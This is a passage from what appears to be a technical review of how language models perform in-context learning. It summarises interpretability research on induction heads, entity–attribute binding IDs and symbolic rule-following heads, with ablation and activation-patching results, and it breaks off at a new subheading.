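Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated both experiments and then removed the grid-shaped part of the activations. Deleting three directions that captured most of the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and deleting the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concluded that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute.

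This is good evidence that the model uses the information in those directions, but it may not use it as a map. If previous-token heads write each word's predecessor into the same directions, deleting those directions would also remove what induction heads match on. Ransome's other results fit this possibility. When the same words were in different places on the grid, the directions changed almost completely, as expected if the directions depend on each word's neighbours.

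Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that Llama-3.1-8B copies earlier material and infers structure in parallel. They patched the final activation from a walk on a grid into a walk on a ring that ended on the same word. In late layers, this moved the model's preference almost fully to the word's grid neighbours, including ones never paired with that word in the ring walk. But induction heads could already have retrieved those neighbours during the grid walk, so the patch may simply have transferred the answer.

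Their steering experiment avoids some of this problem. They computed the average difference between activations on grid walks and on ring walks, and added it to the activations on new ring walks. This recovered about 45% of the difference in preference, whereas a random vector of the same length did almost nothing. Steering was much less effective for pairs that the ring walk had not contained, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as a sign that copying remains important.

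The best test of whether a model goes beyond copying is to use pairs it has never seen together. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that, after long walks on a hidden grid, a model gave higher logits to neighbours than to non-neighbours, even when the step between the neighbours had not appeared in the prompt. Exact copying cannot produce this result, but fuzzy matching might, because mixing makes words with common neighbours similar, and an induction head could then retrieve what followed a similar word. This explanation is speculative, but it would not require the model to have a map of the grid.

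*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) sets a task that can't be solved by copying a neighbour. The prompts gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models a random walk on a grid of words, then examples that paired each word with the word two squares away in a fixed direction. The grid shape formed in the activations, but accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4 by 4 grid and was lower on most other layouts. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the only difficulty.

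Lepori and colleagues also found that models continued a walk well if they had to predict the next word immediately, but struggled if the walk was in the user's message and the prediction came in the reply. The grid shape was about equally clear in both cases. An induction circuit would produce this pattern, because it matches on the current token, and in the reply the current token is no longer the last word of the walk.

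More recent work shows that models can use the grid if the prompt includes worked cases. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete cases before the test, each with its own walk, its own placement of words, and answered examples of the two-step rule. This raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. The worked cases didn't make the grid easier to read from the activations, but they changed which directions encoded it. Removing the grid also hurt performance more, relative to removing random directions, than it did without the worked cases. The removal may also have deleted other information about the task, which the comparison with random directions doesn't rule out.

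"By-product" describes the grid fairly well when the model only has to continue a walk, which it does mostly by copying. It is wrong as a general description, because at least some models can use the same information for a task that copying doesn't solve. Arditi's experiment therefore solidly supports the reuse claim for one kind of task, and Matsutani's result shows a model doing something with the prompt that a plain induction circuit cannot do.

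### Copying meanings instead of tokens

Copying token by token also works poorly for translation, because the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that copy whole words or names. The paper calls these **concept induction heads** and calls the familiar heads, which copy token by token, **token induction heads**.

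To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained random tokens followed by the word, then began to repeat the sequence. They took each head's output at the position just before the word was due to repeat and patched it into a prompt where the word had not appeared earlier. A head that carries only the next token should affect "w". If the patch also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably carried the whole word. In a parallel test with random tokens, they measured the effect on the next token alone.

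In all four models, which had about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, few heads were among the best on both tests. The two groups of heads also tended to attend to different tokens. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", token heads attended to the word's first token and concept heads to its last, where earlier work suggests that models gather a word's meaning.

Ablating each kind of head impaired different tasks. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at listing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense tokens. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense tokens but left translation mostly unharmed. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either kind of head could do it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.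 The separation between the two kinds was also weaker for single-token words.

The abilities that remain after removing token heads are easiest to see in longer passages. With 32 token heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, changing the word order and one preposition. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

Concept heads seem to carry meanings independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed which word was translated but not the target language.

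This revises the 2022 fuzzy-matching proposal. Models do retrieve by meaning, but the heads that do it best are mostly different from those that best copy random tokens. One exception, among the strongest heads for copying tokens in Llama-2-7B, also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next unit whatever its size.

### Recalling a list in order

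Reciting a list requires the model to retrieve an item, output it, and use it to find the next one, which an induction circuit can do by running again at each step. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this with prompts that showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and ended with a new list for the model to repeat. They measured how often the model followed one item with the correct next item:

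| Model | No ablation | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads hurt performance much more than removing 50 random heads in the two instruction-tuned models. The difference was smaller in the base version of Llama, and with 25 heads removed it was slightly reversed. Removing 100 random heads was also very damaging in most of the models, so the comparison at 100 heads is weak evidence about induction heads in particular. Bajaj and colleagues could not run the test on Mistral and Gemma models because those models did not reliably learn the task.

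They also gave the models a much simpler prompt of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. Base Gemma-2-9B assigned about 7% probability to the word that had followed the repeated word the first time. Base Llama-3.1-8B assigned only 0.1%, although it recited the letter lists almost perfectly. A model with induction heads evidently doesn't copy whenever it could. In the list task, the earlier repetitions showed that copying was wanted, so something in the model must use such cues to determine how much retrieval affects the output.

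*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by the same group, tested retrieval that needs two cues. Five triples of random tokens shared the same middle token, and the model saw the first two tokens of one triple and had to supply the third. This has the same structure as "dax: green", where the colon is common to every pair and "dax" identifies the right one. The four transformers usually gave the correct token more probability than the tokens from the other triples. Removing induction heads often spread the probability across all five candidates, which suggests that these heads, or circuits that include them, help combine the cues. Removing many random heads sometimes disturbed the result too.

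The same paper found that Mamba models prefer the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. These models have no attention heads and process text by updating a running summary of fixed size. We therefore can't tell which mechanism a model uses just by seeing it continue a repeated sequence.

### One operation or several?

The forms of retrieval described so far differ in how the model selects a position and in what it copies from there:

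| Form | How the model selects a position | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Token induction | The position's predecessor matches the current token | The next token |
| Pointer arithmetic | The position comes one after an earlier copy of the current token | The next token |
| Concept induction | The position ends the word that is due next | The word's meaning |
| Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small | The position holds a name that other heads have not marked as repeated | The name |

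All four compare vectors to select a position and then move what that position holds. But every attention head does that, so if this is all "retrieval" means, claiming that models reuse retrieval is hardly more than claiming that they are transformers. At the other extreme, the claim could mean that one set of heads does all the retrieving. The ablations by Feucht and colleagues are strong evidence against this, since a model can lose the ability to copy nonsense and still translate.

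The evidence fits an intermediate position, in which models have a small family of operations that each work on a wide range of content. Token induction covers arbitrary tokens, and concept induction covers many words across several languages. This is enough to support the premise that models have operations defined over matches and roles. The premise that different tasks use the same operations may hold for only some pairs of retrieval tasks. Translation and synonym tasks should share many heads, but far fewer with exact copying.

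The family view also limits the reuse claim, because it explains success on a new task only if the task needs a kind of match that some existing head already makes. A few broad kinds of match could cover many tasks. But researchers have continued to add members to the family, including "symbolic" induction heads that match on an item's place in an abstract pattern. Other work finds that heads which represent the task itself matter more than induction heads when a prompt gives a few worked examples. If each new type of task needed its own type of head, "retrieval" would be a shared name for specialized mechanisms rather than an operation that the model reuses across tasks.

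## Binding: keeping track of which value belongs to which item

Retrieval returns the right material only if the model can track which parts of a prompt belong together. Suppose a user tells a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. Both countries are in the prompt and either capital would make sense as an answer, so the model has to represent that Thailand goes with Bob. This is the binding problem, and it comes up whenever a prompt mentions two or more things of the same kind. The model's weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the pairing of Bob with Thailand has to come from the prompt.

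In "dax: green", the two words are almost next to each other, so attention heads that copy information forward from nearby tokens can record the pairing. But closeness is generally a poor guide to which words belong together. In "Alice and Bob live in the capitals of France and Thailand respectively", the country closest to Bob is France, but he is paired with Thailand.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve the problem with abstract tags. The model attaches one tag, or binding ID, to an entity (here a person) and to its attribute (here a country). To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the attribute with the same ID as Bob. If IDs are vectors that the model simply adds to its representation of the content, then

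$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the activation for entity $e$ in pair number $k$ (counting from 0), $f_E(e)$ encodes the entity itself, and $b_E(k)$ is the ID. The second formula does the same for attributes. An entity and its attribute share the number $k$, but the two ID vectors may differ. Since $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ don't depend on the names or countries, the same IDs should work for pairs the model has never seen.

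Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly in LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model. First, they replaced one country's activation with the activation of a different country from the same position in another prompt. The model then answered as if the new country belonged to the original person, and its answer about the other person did not change. Next, they swapped the positions that the attention heads used for the two people, without changing the people's activations. The answers hardly changed. The information about which country belongs to which person is therefore mostly in the activations, not in the token positions.

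The most precise test changes only the IDs. The IDs themselves are not directly measurable, but their differences are. Averaged over 500 samples, the difference between the activations of second and first countries loses most of its dependence on particular countries and leaves $\Delta_A(1)=b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this to the activation for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand gives

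$$f_A(\text{France})+b_A(0)+\Delta_A(1)=f_A(\text{France})+b_A(1)$$

$$f_A(\text{Thailand})+b_A(1)-\Delta_A(1)=f_A(\text{Thailand})+b_A(0)$$

Alice still has ID 0, which now leads to Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok. Swapping the IDs of the two people should have the same effect, and swapping both sides should restore the original answers. The results match these predictions very closely:

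| IDs swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The model scored near zero because it almost always gave the other person's city. If it had merely lost track of which city went with which person, it would have been right about half the time, since there were two possible answers.

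The edited pairs also affect reasoning that depends on them. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, the question stated which colour the resident of each city likes and asked for one person's favourite. The model had to go from person to country, from country to capital, and from capital to colour. Its accuracy was 73% and 79% for the two people. Swapping the IDs on one side reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both brought it back to 71% and 77%.

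### Carrying IDs from one task to another

These results would fit a model with separate IDs for each kind of task. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took the capitals task with three pairs and subtracted the task's own ID differences. This gave all three pairs the same ID, and accuracy fell to about chance. They then added the differences measured on another task.

| Source of the IDs | What the source task pairs | Accuracy on capitals |
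|---|---|---|
| Capitals | People and countries | 0.88 |
| Parallel | The same, with all the people listed before the countries | 0.87 |
| Fruits | People and foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes | Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | People and descriptions of their work | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | – | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |

This is the most direct evidence for a shared binding operation. IDs from the shapes task, which has no people or countries, recovered about 70% of the accuracy that the capitals task's own IDs recovered. This result would be unexpected if the tasks shared only components with no specific role in binding, or if each task used its own dedicated mechanism.

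The poor result for biographies doesn't show that the model binds them in some other way. A biography typically runs to a sentence, but the edit to an attribute covers only its first token, so Feng and Steinhardt did not expect their edits to work on the attributes in this task.

The test also has a narrower scope than the phrase "across tasks" suggests. Capitals was the only target task, and every prompt had the same layout, with an instruction, a list of pairs and a question. Two tasks could also pass the test with somewhat different IDs in the same subspace, because in LLaMA-13b many linear combinations of IDs also worked as IDs, as long as the IDs of different pairs were far enough apart. The result is therefore evidence that tasks reuse a shared subspace, but it doesn't show which heads write the IDs or which ones read them.

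### Binding without an ID

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. The prompt listed two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify by letter. LLaMA-30b could not do this task with the options placed first, so they used tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model. They ran a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied its activations into the first prompt, but only at the end of each option word and at the space after it. This almost completely switched the model's answers.

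If the model had used binding IDs, copying the activations would have changed nothing, because each option word was the same and had the same place in the list in both prompts. The copied activations must have contained the letter itself. In this **direct binding**, the model stores one member of the pair at the position of the other, much as a previous-token head stores a word at the position after it. The exception does not show that one model switches mechanisms between tasks, since the main results come from a different model, LLaMA-30b.

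### IDs as a record of order

In later work, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the IDs come from a low-dimensional subspace that mainly encodes order, and that edits within it change which attribute the model pairs with which entity. On this reading, Bob's ID means "second". *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on this kind of order information as a common finding. The information forms in intermediate layers at the entity's tokens, and the model later moves it to the end of the prompt and uses it there to look up the attribute with the same rank. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies a similar ID swap at the position of the entity in the question, and tests it on entities that were not used to estimate the IDs.

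This is compatible with the experiment in which people exchanged places. The rank is part of the activation, so it moves with the activation when a researcher changes the token's apparent position.

Order is a very general code, since any list, whatever its subject, has a first and a second item. But it may be less useful in a long list, where the model has to tell the eleventh item from the twelfth.

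### Three mechanisms in one model

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that order is only part of the explanation. Their method uses two prompts that share names and foods but pair them differently:

| Prompt | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
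| Altered | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They patched the activation at the last position of the altered prompt into the original, at the layer just before the model looks up the answer. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

- "Jam" means that it contained the rank of the pair, because the altered question was about pair 2. This is the **positional** mechanism.
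- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, which leads to her drink in the original prompt. This is the **lexical** mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer of the altered prompt, which the original prompt also includes. This is the **reflexive** mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store "Tim" at the position of "tea", but not the reverse. To answer who loves tea, it therefore can't look for a name that has "tea" attached. It has to find "tea" first and get from it a pointer back to "Tim".

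The model might also have answered "pie" because the patch carried over a finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an altered prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the patch carried a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the original prompt. Patching one layer later, after the lookup, produced "cod".

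In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on rank for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, rank alone accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others were items from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there. Which of the two dominated depended on whether the question was about the last or the first item in a group, as the direction of information flow would suggest.

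Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. The rank term is a bell curve $\mathcal N$, so it also raises the logits of neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ varies with $i_P$. The other two mechanisms each raise the logit of a single candidate. On one task in Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the formula's probabilities and the model's averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical. A version that used only the rank, with no spread to neighbouring groups, scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by giving all candidates equal probability.

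That comparison overstates the importance of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. With the bell curve alone, the agreement averages about 0.76, so more than half of the improvement over a sharp rank comes from blurring the rank. The other two mechanisms are still necessary for a close fit.

The pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten. The mixture varied with an item's place in the list and in its group, while the overall pattern held across subject matter. This matters for the reuse claim because a model can pair instruments with musicians the same way it pairs people with foods.

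### Several attributes for each item

Rank alone also isn't enough if each item has more than one attribute. In a text that says where Sean and Jose come from and where they live now, two cities belong to Jose. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied such texts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used linear regression on the activation at each city to predict the ranks of the person and the relation ("comes from" might be 1 and "lives in" 2). Two to five directions in the activations were enough for nearly perfect predictions. When they plotted the cities along the top two directions, they saw a rough grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

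The models use this grid. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activation across it, the city's logit was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Large changes along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while changes along random directions had little effect. The code reflects meaning as well as counting, because relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar positions in the subspace.

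The evidence that different domains share a grid is weaker. A regression fitted on one domain predicted the ranks in others with mixed success. Its predictions improved when Dai and colleagues added the average difference between the two domains' activations. They interpret this to mean that the grid keeps its structure but shifts from one domain to another.

If every key in a prompt moves by the same vector $c$, each attention score changes by the same amount, $q^{T}c$, and the softmax weights don't change, so a head could be reused on the shifted grid without adjustment. But Dai and colleagues' formula defines a separate shift for each cell. Separate shifts would align the cells' average positions even if the two grids had quite different shapes, so the improvement is not by itself good evidence of a common structure.

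### One selector for many constructions

A single item can also have different values in different contexts. A cup may be blue in reality, green in a painting and red according to Alice. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether a model has a separate way of selecting the right value for each kind of context, such as beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations.

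They searched at the position of the question for a subspace whose contents, when copied from another prompt, change which value the model gives. The search kept the model's weights fixed and used only one construction, such as "if things were different". They then applied the same subspace to the other constructions. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the original construction, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B.

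Steele and colleagues decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, though some individual runs of Qwen and Falcon fell below it. More impressively, a subspace found with the past tense also worked for the future tense, which the researchers introduced only later. That subspace changed 81% to 90% of answers, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces.

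The search rewards any subspace that controls the answer, even one the model doesn't normally use for selection. A direction calculated from average differences between contexts did no better than random ones. The transfer to constructions outside the search makes an accidental fit less likely, but the result is best read as showing that one set of directions can control many constructions.

Another experiment complicates the idea of a single stored binding, because it suggests that a model can read the same pairing through different directions for different tasks. The prompt included a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace changed every answer about an item's colour and none about who should receive it. Intervening on a different subspace changed every answer about the recipient and 32% of those about the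 colour. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B. In Feng and Steinhardt's harder task, by contrast, editing the IDs did change the conclusions that followed from them.

### When a pairing changes

Prompts often describe changes, such as someone moving an object from one box to another. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models gather the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a record step by step as they read. When an object is removed, models use a tag that suppresses it globally. One would expect this to cause trouble if, for instance, the object later went back into a box. The expected failures do occur, and cancelling the tag partly fixed them.

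Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, worked out in detail how a model handles a swap. Box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompt then says to swap the contents of R and S, and asks what is in R. The model changes the ID it looks for, and the sock keeps its original ID rather than taking the ID of box R. Box R has ID 0, the swap redirects 0 to 1, and the object with ID 1 is the sock.

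In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of these questions right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. Circuits in three other models also kept most or all of their full models' accuracy.

To see how the lookup works, Oh and Demberg edited the IDs in the heads that direct attention to the right object. They changed the ID in the query, in the keys of the boxes and objects, or in both. If these heads match IDs, then changing either side should redirect attention to the other object, and changing both should cancel out. The table gives the shift in attention towards the other object, as a change in the logarithm of a ratio:

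| Model | Random edit | Query only | Keys only | Query and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B fits the prediction very well. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are small. In the Llama models, changing the query does nothing useful and the effects don't cancel, so this kind of matching isn't established there. The edits assume that an ID is a simple direction in the query and the keys, but the Llama models may encode it differently.

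Rebinding at the point of retrieval is consistent with the reuse claim, because a model that has learned to look things up by ID can handle a swap by changing the ID, without a second system for updating records. But the suppression tag for removals is an extra mechanism that we wouldn't expect from retrieval or binding.

### How many pairs a model can hold

Even a fully general binding operation helps with a new task only if it can handle enough pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list that assigned a one-word task to each entity, then asked for the task of one of them. They defined $K_{50}$ as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. For 11 models with at most 3 billion weights, it followed

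$$K_{50}=c\,N^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $c$ is a constant. Doubling the size of a model thus goes with about 1.8 times as many pairs. The fit is loose ($R^2=0.73$), and the 11 models come from only four families.

A coarser measurement covered 29 models with up to 12 billion weights. Models trained with pre-2023 methods typically reached the halfway point at 3 pairs, and newer ones at 16. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion weights, so size alone did not help them. However, the more detailed measurements on small models showed no clear effect of training method after controlling for size. These results don't establish a limit for today's largest models.

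Unrelated text between the list and the question also hurts recall. With eight pairs, 256 tokens of filler reduced the median accuracy of eight models from 54% to 20%. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments with longer lists, filler between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made rank less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about rank almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

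Ravulapalli and Chadha also checked which questions models get wrong. An item's position in the list predicted errors fairly well in some models and weakly in others. Once position was known, the overlap between different entities' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. This fits the idea that rank becomes unreliable, but we can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model failed to store a pairing or stored it and failed to find it.

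### Does "the same binding operation" survive?

Taken literally, the claim that in-context learning reuses the same binding operation is false. Models bind by rank, by storing one member of a pair with the other, and by pointers, and at least one model used direct binding for lettered options. But the claim would still hold in a looser sense if a model applied the same mixture of mechanisms to different tasks, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results on ten tasks suggest that two models do roughly that. Differences between Gemma and Llama don't seriously weaken the claim, because it concerns different tasks within one model, but evidence from one model family may not carry over to another.

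A shared representation may not have the same effect in every prompt. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small models sentences such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and isolated a component of the activations that was largely the same whichever person the question was about. A single direction fitted on one set of names captured 80% to 89% of this component for new names. Yet in Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same vector at the same strength pushed the model towards the correct colour in one kind of prompt and away from it in another, depending on how later parts of the model responded.

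Shu's component mainly distinguishes prompts where the two people have the same colour from prompts where their colours differ, so it is not a binding ID. The warning still applies to binding IDs, because finding the same directions in two tasks does not guarantee that the model uses them in the same way. Feng and Steinhardt's transfer test is stronger because it measured whether the borrowed vectors restored correct answers, which they largely did for three of the four other tasks.

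Most of this evidence comes from lists or templates, where rank is an unusually convenient code. Ordinary sentences also require a model to bind people to roles, such as who treated whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, could read these roles almost perfectly from the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, across active, passive and several other constructions. This shows that the information is present in a form that generalises to new pairs of people, but not that the models use binding IDs to represent it. Binding arbitrary tokens to roles in a newly given rule is a further step, and even with a shared code, a model may use different heads when the wording of a task changes.

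The claim that models reuse the same binding operation is therefore easiest to defend if it means that they use a common code to tell items apart in prompts that list them. Even in those prompts, binding and retrieval are less separate than the claim implies. The lexical mechanism and direct binding both store an item's identity alongside its value, as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit, and retrieval later matches against what binding stored. Binding by rank is more distinct from retrieval, because the model finds the value through a number that neither the item word nor the value word contains.

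## Applying a new rule to arbitrary symbols

With retrieval and binding, a model can return a value that the prompt contains. Some prompts require more, because their examples demonstrate a rule that the model has to apply to new material. This one uses nonsense tokens:

> iac ^ ilege ^ iac  
> ptest ^ yi ^ ptest  
> ks ^ ixe ^

The third item in each line repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". This is called an ABA rule. Under an ABB rule, the third item would repeat the second, and the answer would be "ixe".

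An ordinary induction head can't find the right answer, "ks". The current token is "^", and the tokens that have followed "^" so far are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". "ks" isn't among them because it comes at the start of a line. Matching on "ixe ^" doesn't help either, since "ixe" has occurred only once.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave prompts of this kind to a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so familiar associations between words could not help. With two complete examples in the prompt, the model was right 95% of the time.

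### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, with different attention heads for each:

| Heads | Layers | Position where they act | What they attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | Third item of each complete line | The earlier copy of the same token | The item's role, A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | End of the prompt | The third item of each complete line | The role of the next token, A |
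| Retrieval heads | Late | End of the prompt | The item with role A in the last line | The token "ks" |

In the first line, a symbol abstraction head compares the second "iac" with the tokens before it and finds a match at the start of the line. It then moves mostly the matched token's position in the line, whereas an ordinary copying head would move the token's identity. The output therefore amounts to "same as the first item", which is role A. The second line gives the same result with completely different tokens. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports heads with this behaviour in the first layer of the paper's own model.

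At the end of the prompt, the symbolic induction heads attend to the third item of each complete line. Both items have role A, so the heads write A as the role of the next token. The retrieval heads then attend to the item with role A in the last line, "ks", and copy it.

The symbolic induction heads seem to choose where to attend by matching an item's place in its line. Ordinary induction heads match on the preceding token, so Yang and colleagues used four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB to test whether the symbolic heads match on the preceding role. The keys and queries fitted an item's place (correlations of 0.73 and 0.63) better than the role of the item before it (0.29 and 0.33). Matching by place works well when every line has the same layout, as in this task, but it might fail on irregular examples.

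The last stage depends on binding, because "ks" must already carry role A when the retrieval heads search for it. At that point "ks" has not yet been repeated, so only its position at the start of its line can mark it as A. Role A therefore looks much like the order information that models use to bind items in lists. Yang and colleagues assume that something like binding IDs attaches the roles to the tokens, but they did not test this.

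### Separating the role from the token

A component that carries the role A and a component that carries the token "ks" both help to produce the same answer. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues used two kinds of activation patching. The original prompt was always an ABA prompt like the one above, and the donor prompt differed from it in one respect:

| What differs | Donor prompt (separators left out) | Donor's answer | Expected answer after patching |
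|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ks | ixe |
| The tokens' order in the last line | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ixe | ixe |

The first donor follows the ABB rule, but its answer is still "ks", so patching a component that carries only the answer token changes nothing. Patching one that carries the role replaces A with B, and the model should then answer with the second item of the original prompt, "ixe". The second donor keeps the same rule, so patching from it has an effect only if the component carries the token. Yang and colleagues also ran both tests with the two rules swapped.

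They scored each patch by

$$s=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{original}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the expected new answer minus the logit of the original answer. When the donor had a different rule, patches had an effect in early layers at the third item of each line, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. When the donor had the tokens in a different order, the effect came later, also at the end of the prompt. This is the order that the three stages predict.

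Ablation showed that the model needs all three kinds of head. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly every head in the model to do as much damage. They measured the damage only on this task, so the ablations don't show how specific these heads are to following rules.

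The symbolic induction heads are mostly not the familiar induction heads. Across all heads in the model, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 (0.11 in the extended version of the paper) between a head's score in the rule test and its tendency to act as an induction head on repeated random tokens. A few heads could still do both jobs, but the patching test also supports the distinction, because a head that only copied tokens could not have changed the answer when both prompts had the same one. The abstract step is therefore not ordinary copying, although the final step, in which the retrieval heads fetch "ks", is close to it.

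The correlation with the heads that write function vectors (activations that encode the task the examples demonstrate) was much higher, at 0.82, or 0.86 in the extended version. Predicting a role, as Yang and colleagues call it, may therefore be much the same as what others call representing the task.

The heads' outputs are not perfectly abstract, because they also carry some information about which tokens were in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs across prompts to test whether they were more alike when the role was the same or when the token was the same. For symbol abstraction heads, the similarities correlated 0.56 with the pattern expected from roles and 0.24 with the pattern expected from tokens. But a simple linear decoder could read the role from either kind of abstract head with about 98% accuracy on tokens it had not been trained on (chance was 50%), so part of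 the output represents the role in the same way whatever the token is. Decoding doesn't show that the model uses this part. Testing that requires an intervention.

### The same heads with one example and with ten

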